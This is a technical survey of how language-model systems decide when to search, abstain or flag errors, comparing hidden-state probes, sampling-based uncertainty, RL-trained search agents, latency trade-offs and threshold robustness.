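The trigger was most useful where documents could make answers worse. Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA was 0.756 without documents, 0.742 with them, and 0.765 when the system searched on only 19% of the questions.

### Why documents may not help an unsure model

A search can return passages about the right people and events that lack the one fact the question asks for. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 open models 300 questions with such passages and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents did not contain the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions. The paper also cites a result by Joren and colleagues, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Searching can therefore lead an uncertain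 model to answer wrongly when it might otherwise have declined.

Chen, Hua and Xiao propose checking the retrieved passages themselves with RINSE, a scorer that uses only the question and the passages. It checks for parts of the question that the passages leave out and for a passage that contains a possible answer, and it uses a small language model to estimate whether the passages together are enough. RINSE ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones in 83.7% of matched pairs, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model given the same task. Because it needs search results, RINSE can't help a system decide whether to search in the first place, but it can help the system decide afterwards whether to answer, search again or decline.

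Documents can also leave a model less certain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model judged whether another model's answer to a factual question was true or false. Its uncertainty was the entropy of the probabilities it gave to those two verdicts. If the entropy was too high, the system added three web results and the model judged again. If the entropy was still too high, the system abstained. The web results raised uncertainty on 14% to 29% of the items.

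The search didn't necessarily do harm in all those cases, because a page that contradicts a mistaken verdict should make the model less sure of it. Web results improved the average accuracy of the verdicts in every combination of models and datasets, and in one case raised it from 44% to 88%. They also let the system abstain much less often. With the error rate capped at 20%, an 8-billion-parameter judge could deliver verdicts on 7% of one set of Natural Questions answers without search and 82% with it. Checking a supplied answer may well be easier than finding one, so the gains for ordinary question answering could be smaller.

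Uncertainty can also arise from a conflict in what the model has learned. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, illustrate this with two football clubs. A model's training data may contain too little about Forest Green Rovers for it to name the team's coach, and more reasoning won't help. The data probably includes several Chelsea coaches, each correct at some time, so they argue that the model should reason for longer, list the candidates and pick the most recent. Both questions would make a model uncertain, and its drafts might disagree on both, but only the first clearly needs a search.

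They propose training two probes on hidden states from a single pass through the model. One would estimate how often the fact appeared in the training text, and a low value would trigger a search. The other would estimate the entropy over the competing versions of the fact, and a high value would trigger more reasoning.

Their preliminary experiments used semantic entropy and a score computed from token probabilities, rather than either probe, to decide when Llama 2 7B should search on Natural Questions. Accuracy rose by 5.9% and 4.7% over never searching, and by 3.3% and 2.1% over always searching. This supports searching selectively, but neither score separates missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. The Chelsea example also shows a limit of the proposal. Reasoning can at best find the latest coach in the training text, so the system still needs to search if the club has appointed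 someone since then.

### Models that learn to call search themselves

Developers can also skip the separate trigger and train the model to request documents. Self-RAG, from 2023, is an early example. *RetrievalQA* (2024) describes its special tokens, which include one for requesting documents and others for assessing its own output. The search agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly learn by reinforcement. The model attempts a question, writing search queries as it reasons, and receives a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes rewards that reflect both whether the answer is correct and the resources used in searching.

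If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model learns to search all the time. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with a method called Search-R1. The model searched on every test question, although it could have answered 27.6% from memory. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same tendency during training. By step 50, the model almost never answered without searching, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. Training did not discourage unnecessary searches because the reward did not penalize them and they sometimes helped.

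To remedy this, Tang and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed penalty for each search, but the model began to avoid searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the model without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. The two papers solve this problem in different ways, and their labels measure different things.

AdaSearch first trains the model to answer both with and without searching. It then has the model answer each training question several times from memory, and labels the question "yes" if enough of the answers are correct and "no" otherwise. Finally, it trains the model to reason about whether it knows enough and to predict this label. In use, the model writes out its reasoning and makes this decision before it writes any answer. The label reflects only *p*, so a question that the model cannot answer even with a search still counts as one that needs a search.

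SAAS comes closer to measuring retrieval benefit. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. If enough attempts succeed with search disabled, every search lowers the reward. If none succeeds with search disabled but at least one succeeds with it enabled, the reward falls only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. In all other cases, searches are not penalized. The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, and only after the model has learned to search well.

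Because SAAS repeats this comparison throughout training, the labels are updated as the model changes. In one training run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Many labels from the start of training would have been wrong by the end. A probe has the same problem whenever developers retrain the model it reads.

The table gives averages over seven datasets for two sizes of Qwen2.5. HiPRAG, another reinforcement learning method, penalises individual searches that it classifies as unnecessary.

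| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Searches per question | Accuracy, 7B | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 23.1% | 0 | 29.1% | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

With the larger model, SAAS was about one point less accurate than HiPRAG and made fewer than half as many searches. Its averages don't show whether the searches it skipped were needless. The AdaSearch paper criticizes search counts in general for not distinguishing useful searches from needless ones.

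A model's choice not to search may also be evidence about whether its answer is correct. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) let a model decide when to search while solving school mathematics problems. The model searched on only 92 of 1,319 problems, yet its accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a net gain of about 84 problems. The retrieved documents could explain the whole gain only if nearly every search had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The paper treats the decision not to search as a reliable sign that the model is confident and correct. This makes the decision informative about *p*, but it doesn't show that the searches helped.

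AdaSearch and SAAS both give a refusal zero reward, the same as a wrong answer, so the model has no incentive to decline. SAAS also doesn't penalise searching when every attempt fails, so the model can keep searching for answers that don't exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that a range of models searched repeatedly on unanswerable questions. Access to search raised their accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average, but lowered their accuracy in declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%.

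## Cost, timing and reliability compared

The designs covered so far differ most in how much text the model has written by the time the system decides. The table shows this for each design, along with what it needs and where it tends to fail.

| Design | When it reads its signal | Answers written before the decision | Training data | Access | Possible actions | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
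| Question classifier (Adaptive-RAG) | Before the model runs | None | Labelled questions | Text | Search | No view of the model's state |
| Correctness direction or prefill probe | End of prompt | None | Marked questions, from a few hundred | Hidden states | Decline, search, change model | New kinds of question |
| Internal Confidence | End of prompt | None | None, except to set the threshold | Hidden states | Search, change model | Weak ranking |
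| Name-recognition features | At the name in the prompt | None | Known and unknown names | Hidden states | Decline | Familiar name, unknown fact |
| AdaSearch and SAAS | During reasoning | None | Graded attempts at each question | Training the model | Search | No reward for declining |
| SeaKR | End of each drafted sentence | 20 drafts per sentence | None, except to set the threshold | Hidden states | Search, choose a passage | Errors repeated in every draft |
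| Probing-RAG | After a draft | 1 per decision | 26,060 graded drafts | Hidden states | Search again | Searches that cannot help |
| PULSE | After each reasoning step | Part of one | 4,348 labelled steps | Hidden states | Search, rewrite the step | Poorly matched documents |
| Stated confidence | After a provisional answer | 1 | None, except to set the threshold | Text | Search | Overconfidence |
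| Semantic entropy | After repeated answers | About 10 | None | Text | Decline, search, flag | Errors repeated in every answer |
| Semantic entropy probe | End of prompt or answer | 0 or 1 | Ten sampled answers per question | Hidden states | Decline, flag | Errors repeated in every answer |
| Token-by-token probe | At every token | Part of one | Long answers with labelled details | Hidden states | Flag a detail, stop | Real details, false connection |
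| HARISSA | End of prompt and of each answer | 0 to skip, 1 or more to deliver | Marked answers from each option | Hidden states and fine-tuning | Reason longer, change model, ask a person | Weak early signal on medical questions |

### What a draft costs

Suppose a model takes 0.1 seconds to read a prompt and 5 seconds to write a direct answer. An answer with a search takes 8 seconds, including the time to fetch and read the documents, and the system flags 30% of questions for a search. If it decides before generation, the average time per question is

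0.1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.0 seconds

If it decides after a draft, every question takes the 5 seconds for the draft, and the flagged ones take a further 8:

0.1 + 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.5 seconds

Searching for every question would take 8 seconds, so the system that drafts first is only half a second faster. The assumed reading time is realistic, since Alkiek and colleagues measured 0.04 to 0.22 seconds for models of 2 to 27 billion parameters.

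The early decision saves 1.5 seconds on average, the time the other system spends on drafts it throws away (the flagged share multiplied by the time per draft, 0.3 × 5 seconds). Whether this saving outweighs any errors added by the weaker early signal depends on how much the operator values accuracy. For its server, HARISSA treats half a second as equivalent to one percentage point of accuracy, so saving 1.5 seconds would justify losing up to 3 points. For a single device, it treats 10 seconds as equivalent to one point, so the same saving would justify losing only 0.15 points.

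An operator can partly make up for a weak early signal by flagging more questions. A searched answer takes only 3 seconds longer than a direct one, so the early system could flag 80% of questions before its average response time reached 7.5 seconds. The extra searches would catch more of the model's errors but could also make some correct answers wrong.

How much time an early decision saves depends on when the model reasons at length. If it does so on every question, a direct answer might take 60 seconds and a searched one 63. Deciding early would then average 61.0 seconds and deciding after a draft 79.0, so the saving grows to 18 seconds. If the model instead drafts a short answer in 5 seconds and reasons for 60 only on flagged questions, the averages are 21.6 and 23.1 seconds, and the saving is again 1.5 seconds. Each needless flag now wastes 55 seconds, so the saving disappears if the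 early signal wrongly flags 3 more questions in every 100. HARISSA's single-device policy faced a similar trade-off and never skipped the short answer.

A system can also decide partway through the reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a method that can abstain at any point stopped, on average, in the first half of the reasoning, even when it abstained on only 10% of questions. Stopping the flagged 60-second answers a quarter of the way through would cut the 79.0 seconds to 65.5. Waiting longer may add little to the signal. *DRIFT* (2026) tested an error detector on a 7-billion-parameter model's multi-step answers, and using the whole answer instead of the first 5% raised the detector's AUROC by only 0.049.

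Drafts also use computation that the user's waiting time doesn't reflect. For 100 questions with 30 flagged, a system that decides early generates 100 answers and one that writes a single draft generates 130. One that writes 20 full drafts per question generates 2,030, even if it shows the user one of the drafts. Twenty drafts as long as HARISSA's direct answers to medical questions would come to 11,300 tokens, more than twice the length of one answer with long reasoning. A server can write the 20 side by side, so the user may wait little more than 5 seconds. But Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that serving software processes tokens from many users' requests in each pass through the model, so on a busy server the extra drafts take up capacity that other people's questions could use. SeaKR limits the extra computation by drafting one sentence at a time.

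A probe takes almost no time to run. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) reports about a microsecond for its probe, compared with 251 milliseconds for the model's pass over the input. Khatri ran eight small neural-network probes at every token of a small model on a laptop processor, which added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds. The probes' share of the time would be larger on a fast graphics card, where each step is faster.

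### What the user sees

An early trigger can stop a false statement from reaching the user, but in a live service the model may generate a few tokens before it stops. Khatri's software, Undercurrent, runs probes inside the programs that serve language models. In one test, a probe at the last prompt token detected an insult and aborted the request, but the model had already generated one token, a line break. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, at least one extra token is normal and a few are possible under heavy load. A system that must show none of a blocked answer therefore has to hold back the first few tokens.

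The early signal is also a single number for the whole answer. If the model is about to write a 500-word biography with one wrong date, the system can use the signal to withhold the biography or search first, but not to locate the error. A token-level flag can mark the date itself. However, chat services usually stream their answers word by word, so the user may have read the date by the time the flag appears.

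Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured this delay on 2,700 answers in which people had marked every passage that the source documents did not support. The detectors used the text and token probabilities, not hidden states. Itkin set them to raise one false alarm per 100 supported tokens on average, which is roughly one in every error-free answer of typical length (about 120 tokens). The best detector caught fewer than a third of the unsupported passages, and its alarms came 11 to 13 tokens after the passage began. The average unsupported passage was about 11 tokens long, so a typical alarm came just as the passage was ending.

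The delay is easier to fix than the missed passages. Showing the text slightly late would be enough, and holding back 12 tokens takes about 0.2 seconds at the speed Alkiek and colleagues measured for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Signals from inside the model may react faster. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) combines activations from several layers into a score, which crossed the alarm threshold about 1.2 tokens after an error began. In the sentence "The capital of France is Zurich", the score rose sharply near "Zurich". PoP caught 68.4% of the invented names and similar details, and 71.8% of its flags were correct. Itkin's figures come from different data, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the hidden states. The paper adds that anyone using such a score to halt a model must also count false interruptions and the extra work of starting again.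 More than a quarter of PoP's flags were wrong, so that extra work could be considerable.

A late confidence score is a bigger problem when the model acts as well as writes. An agent may be unable to undo sending an email or deleting a file, so Lin and colleagues argue that a score at the final step comes too late. In their experiments with runs of up to 50 steps, averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

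### When a threshold stops working

A trigger can fail on a new kind of question even if its score still ranks the questions well. For example, the correctness direction from TriviaQA ranked questions about cities well, but with its old threshold it was right only half the time. A change of language can have a similar effect.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tests probes on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. Three models answered questions about a supplied passage in English, Hindi and Hinglish, and Singh read the hidden states at the last prompt token and the last answer token. The table shows results for probes trained only on English and tested on Hinglish.

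| Model | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Hinglish | Prefill probe on Hinglish (AUROC) | Answer probe on Hinglish (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 5.9% | 0.876 | 0.934 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | under 1% | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.4% | 0.898 | 0.924 |

The answer probe did better than the prefill probe for every model, by 0.022 to 0.058. Probes trained on Hindi did better still, with AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.991. Singh concludes that the signal holds up well when languages are mixed.

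But Singh tested only how well the probe ranks answers, and the fall in accuracy would make a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose a threshold lets through 80% of Qwen's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones in both languages. In English, the system would deliver correct answers to 65.2% of all questions and wrong answers to 3.7%, so about 5% of the delivered answers would be wrong. In Hinglish, it would deliver correct answers to 4.7% and wrong answers to 18.8%, so 80% of the delivered answers would be wrong. The probe ranks answers equally well in both cases, but in Hinglish it has many more wrong answers to filter out.

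The high AUROCs also need some caution. Qwen's English-trained prefill probe scored 0.876 on Hinglish but only 0.771 on English itself, so the wrong Hinglish answers seem to have been unusually easy to recognise. One possible reason is the marking, which counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer. This would mark a correct answer in the other language as wrong, so a probe might partly predict which language the model will answer in. Singh also made the Hinglish artificially, by replacing some content words in Hindi text with English ones from a dictionary.

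A less drastic change in the questions can also make a threshold unreliable. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on the probability of the chosen option in school science questions, aiming to keep errors among delivered answers below 10%. When new questions had the same mix of difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded the limit in 11% of trials. When hard questions rose from a third of the total to a half, it exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, although many of these failures must have been small because the average error rate was 9.9%. Using separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated these failures. The researchers had defined difficulty by the same score they used for the thresholds, so they repeated the test using another model's score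 to define difficulty. The single threshold still failed in 31% of trials, compared with 2% for the separate thresholds.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect. With a new template, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold on examples with the new template reduced the error rate to 6.7%. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports similar failures when one threshold on the highest option probability is used for several tasks. A small Qwen model exceeded a 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests. The paper suggests that the tasks' different numbers of options caused this, because a top probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with ten. A learned score that accounted for the number of options exceeded the limit in 5 tests.

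Those thresholds used output probabilities, but hidden-state probes have the same problem. Ben-Ami and colleagues trained probes at the last prompt token of video models to detect whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. One probe was right 14% of the time with a threshold carried over from other data and 87% of the time with a new one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes were quite sensitive to a shorter prompt, even on the model that had supplied their training data. Training the model further can also weaken a probe. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), the rate of correct abstentions at the strictest setting fell from 67.9% to 61.9% after the researchers retrained the model to answer better. The paper does not establish whether the probe's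 ranking got worse or only its calibration.

Changing the threshold can't help if the scores don't rank good answers above bad ones. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a direction built from pairs of supplied examples separated good examples from bad with an AUROC of 0.943. On answers the model generated itself, the same direction had an AUROC of 0.477, about the same as chance.

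Some thresholds carry over to new data. *Knowing When to Quit* set thresholds on one random half of a test set and came within 1.2 percentage points of the intended abstention rate on the other, although both halves came from the same source. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) ran a stronger test, setting thresholds for long answers on one benchmark and using them on another. Error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, despite some loss. Calibration can also partly carry over to new languages. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the calibration error on mathematics problems in new languages was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities.

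Salem and colleagues' results indicate how many marked answers an operator needs to reset a threshold for a new source of questions. With 25 marked questions from that source, they could not certify any threshold for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because even 25 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of 11%. With 50, the system could answer 28% of new questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%, about as many as if the source had not changed.

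### Who can read the hidden states

Only the developer of a closed model can read its hidden states and run a probe on them, though the developer could share the probe's score with users. Otherwise, everyone else can use these triggers only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

Even then, the serving software may make the hidden states hard to read. Khatri notes that the usual extension points in these programs expose only the scores for the next token. Undercurrent has to match the numbers in a shared batch to each user's request at every step. For Llama-type models in vLLM, the obvious place to read gives the output of a single feed-forward step instead of the full hidden state. A probe would still produce a score from that output, and the score would not show that the wrong numbers had been used.

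Users of closed models can ask for stated confidence, compare repeated answers, or have a second model read the finished answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) takes the third approach for answers based on retrieved documents. An open "observer" model reads the documents, question and answer in one pass, and a probe on its hidden states estimates whether the answer contains anything the documents don't support. Each probe was trained on 15,090 human-checked answers. With observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes scored AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on answers from six models, including GPT-4, and took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer. Asking the same observers whether the answer was supported gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728.

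The observer's probe also has a threshold problem. Rathmayr and colleagues measured its F1, which combines the share of unsupported answers caught with the share of flags that were right. At the default threshold, F1 was 0.74 to 0.76 across all the answers, 35% of which contained unsupported material. It fell to about 0.40 for the two models that had unsupported material in near 10% of their answers. Running the observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

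An observer's hidden states reflect its own reading of the text, so they can't show whether the closed model was unsure. This probe checks only whether the documents support an answer, so a false claim copied faithfully from an inaccurate page would pass. Because the observer needs the finished answer, it can't save time by deciding before generation.

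## Where each design assumes self-knowledge is found

Every trigger assumes that evidence of a likely mistake can be found in a particular place. If that assumption is false for a given model or type of question, a better threshold won't fix the trigger. The designs described so far make six such assumptions, each with a known weakness.

| Assumed location | Premise | Designs | Weak spot |
|---|---|---|---|
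| Processing of the question | By the end of the prompt, the hidden state differs between questions the model will get right and wrong | P(IK), correctness direction, IntroLM, HARISSA's prefill check | HARISSA's prefill probes averaged only 0.63 on medical exam questions |
| Recognition of a name | The hidden state at a name shows whether the model knows facts about it | KEEN, name-recognition features | The smallest Bielik model recognised famous athletes but passed strict marking on none |
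| Agreement among possible answers | A model that knows a fact gives the same answer every time | SeaKR, semantic entropy and its probes | False answers that the model repeats |
| The written answer | Hidden states at the answer's tokens differ when the answer is wrong | Probing-RAG, PULSE, token-by-token probes, HARISSA's answer check | Repeated false answers are hard to recognise here too |
| A report from the model | The model can express its chance of success as a token or a number | AdaSearch, Self-REF, stated confidence | Gemini's stated confidence was more than twice its accuracy |
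| The question's wording | Hard questions look hard, so the system needs nothing from the model | Adaptive-RAG, classifiers on public data | Some classifiers chose the same action for most of a dataset |

### Four observation points

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, sort methods by what they read from the model. They distinguish four observation points, in the order in which the model computes them:

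1. Component updates are the vectors that individual attention heads and feed-forward steps add to a hidden state.
2. Hidden states are the running totals of those updates.
3. Token probabilities are the next-token probabilities computed from a hidden state.
4. Meanings are the possible answers and their probabilities, grouped as in semantic entropy.

Each step discards information. Many sets of updates add up to the same hidden state. Normalisation removes a hidden state's length, so *h* and 2*h* give the same token probabilities. Grouping by meaning merges "Ljubljanica" with "the Ljubljanica river". An earlier point therefore carries all the information in a later one, and usually more. A system could in principle compute any token-probability score from the hidden states, but could not recover the hidden states from the probabilities.

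Whether the lost information matters depends on what the system needs. If it only needs to know how widely the answers differ in meaning, it can ignore their wording. Liang and colleagues also caution that their ordering concerns the information available, which a particular method may be unable to use. Drafts can therefore help even though the prompt already determines the spread of possible answers. A linear probe cannot carry out the rest of the model's computation, so 20 drafts may reveal a disagreement that the probe misses.

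The researchers tested the ordering by training classifiers to predict correctness from progressively larger sets of features. In the table, each row includes the features of the rows below it. PopQA contains factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

| Earliest point included | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
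| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

The AUROCs mostly follow the predicted order, but the gaps are small. Hidden states helped most with wrong answers that the model gave confidently. The classifiers had a finished answer and 20 further samples to work from, so the results don't show how much a prefill state reveals by itself.

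This classification separates some designs that look alike. Internal Confidence starts from hidden states at every layer but converts each one into token probabilities, so it belongs at the third point. DRAGIN also uses attention weights, which belong to the component updates. Adaptive-RAG uses none of the four points. The classification leaves out timing, so it places the prefill state and the answer state at the same point.

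### Three claims and their evidence

The conclusion that a model knows what it knows combines three claims, which need different evidence. A probe that predicts errors well does not by itself establish all three.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode correctness | Accurate predictions on questions kept out of training | The probe has memorised its training questions |
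| The model uses this information | Changing the information inside the model changes its behaviour | The signal is a by-product with no effect |
| The information is about this model | The probe beats predictors that see only the text or another model's hidden states | The probe detects questions that are hard for any model |

None of the claims implies the others. A model that declined every question mentioning a recent year would be using information from its hidden states, but that information would be about the question's date. A hidden state could also reflect a failed attempt to recall a fact without affecting whether the model answers.

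Most of the designs have evidence for the first claim, although even this is easy to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that an earlier paper's results on the same model were inflated because a random split put examples from the same question in both the training and test sets. Fine-tuning raises a different problem. When a model is tuned to predict its own correctness, as HARISSA's is, a probe on it partly measures what the tuning added.

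### Comparing a model with other models

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes how a probe can succeed by recognising subjects the model is weak in, such as history, without detecting the model's state. This weakness is a fact about the model, but anyone could learn it from a record of marked answers.

A stricter test compares a model's hidden states with those of other models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same questions and recorded each model's hidden state at the last token. They trained a probe on each model's states to predict whether one target model would answer correctly. If the target's hidden states contain private information about its own success, the probe trained on them should do best.

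On complete test sets, probing the target model's own hidden states generally had no advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs of one model's success also predicted the other's. A second test used the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with the target's own hidden states than with the best alternative, averaged over layers.

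| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models differ | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, models differ | MATH, models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

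Where the models differed, a model's own hidden states had a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. Much of the remaining signal reflected the subject matter, since probes still predicted correctness fairly well after the researchers cut the factual questions down to names and nouns.

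Testing only on questions where the two models disagree also makes the alternative look worse, because a probe that has learned to detect the other model's success will make wrong predictions on those questions. The result is good evidence that some model-specific information exists, but the full test sets are a better measure of its practical value. In practice, a system would still read its own model's hidden states, because the model computes them anyway.

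*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage in larger models. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to judge their own and each other's answers to exam questions. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, which the paper attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers. In the P(IK) study, by contrast, each of two models was slightly better at predicting its own success. Neither comparison separated out the questions on which the models disagreed.

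### A test with obscure old facts

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses an unusually demanding text-only comparison. Many test sets combine famous old facts with events from after the model's training data ends, so a probe can predict failure from a recent date. The paper's 784 questions also include obscure older facts, such as who won best actor at the 1968 Oscars. The strongest text-only baseline could also use a label for each question's expected difficulty, which a working system would not have.

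For Qwen3 1.7B, a probe on the prefill state predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline across all questions and 3.0 points more accurately on the older ones, but 2.5 points less accurately on the obscure ones. Only the gain across all questions persisted when the test was repeated on resampled data.

The same hidden states were much better at showing whether the model was about to decline or give a wrong answer. On this task the probe beat the baselines by 7.4 points, and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the cutoff, the only ones the model declined. The model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It predicts the first of these words at the position the probe reads, so that position has to encode whether the model will refuse.

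An intervention supports this reading. The paper took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the hidden state towards refusal by 0.9 times the state's length. The response then opened with a word typical of refusals in 97% of cases, but only 30% of responses ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the hidden state produced about the same share of refusals. A strong push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction controls how the response begins but has little effect on which facts are available to the model.

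On balanced samples of PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the text-only baselines by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3 1.7B. Most of Llama's gain remained with refusals excluded. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, since the gain on PopQA was only 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3 4B. The paper suggests that Llama's developers may have strengthened the signal by training it to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly. The baselines were simple classifiers, so a stronger text model might narrow the gap. Even so, the Qwen result doesn't generalize to all small models.

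### Two answers to the same question

Once a model starts reasoning, its visible text also contains information about how the attempt is going. In the looped-model study, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on logic questions after 48 tokens of reasoning, no better than the 0.770 reached by DeBERTa fine-tuned on the same prompts and tokens.

That match depended partly on which answer was marked. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and the original labels used its last answer. When *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used the first answer instead, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. But question difficulty was also a strong predictor. On 1,164 further questions, labelled by the first answer, token probabilities and six facts about the question gave an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone gave 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734,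 but the interval for the gain was −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero. One of the six facts was which option was correct, so a real system could not use that baseline.

To hold question difficulty constant, the paper compared two sampled answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, where chance is 50%. The baseline, which used token probabilities and facts about the question, did so in 52%. Question difficulty therefore cannot explain everything the probe detects.

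However, the information the probe used was also available in the text. A simple word-frequency classifier given the same tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, and DeBERTa did about as well. In most pairs across the whole set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe was right in 76% of these pairs and 52% of the others. It may have been detecting that the model reached a conclusion too quickly, which would also show in the text.

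This experiment can support only designs that read the model's output, because two sampled answers to the same question share a prefill state. The result may also be limited to one model and task. The probe was right in 57% of pairs for a related version of the model and in 53% for the original model on school mathematics problems, and both intervals include chance.

### Does the model use the signal?

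Intervening on name-recognition features can make a model answer or decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked whether confidence in an answer has a similar effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave models factual questions with four options, first without and then with a fifth option to abstain. The probability GPT-4o assigned to its first answer predicted whether it later abstained. The effect of this probability was about ten times as strong as the effects of question difficulty, wording and the availability of related documents.

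They then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction from low to high confidence. They built the direction only from questions the model had answered correctly, so it did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

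This is strong evidence that the model acts on the signal, but the signal is a weak predictor of whether the model's answer is correct. Between the two extremes of steering, accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering left the answers unchanged, accuracy on the additional questions the model answered was about 51%, so it had hardly been singling out questions it would get wrong when it abstained. A probe at the last prompt token predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

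Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the steering direction may partly represent a preference for abstaining, the fifth option. The signal also appeared only after the model had read the options. At the end of the question, the hidden states contained almost no information about the later confidence scores, so the finding may not apply to open questions, which have no options to read.

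A model's stated confidence also seems to influence its behaviour. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction in Gemma 4 31B that was independent of confidence based on token probabilities. Steering this part towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

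Systems that rely on the model's own report assume that the model can introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that can't be reproduced from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states. Merely using them is not enough, since a model uses its hidden states for everything it does.

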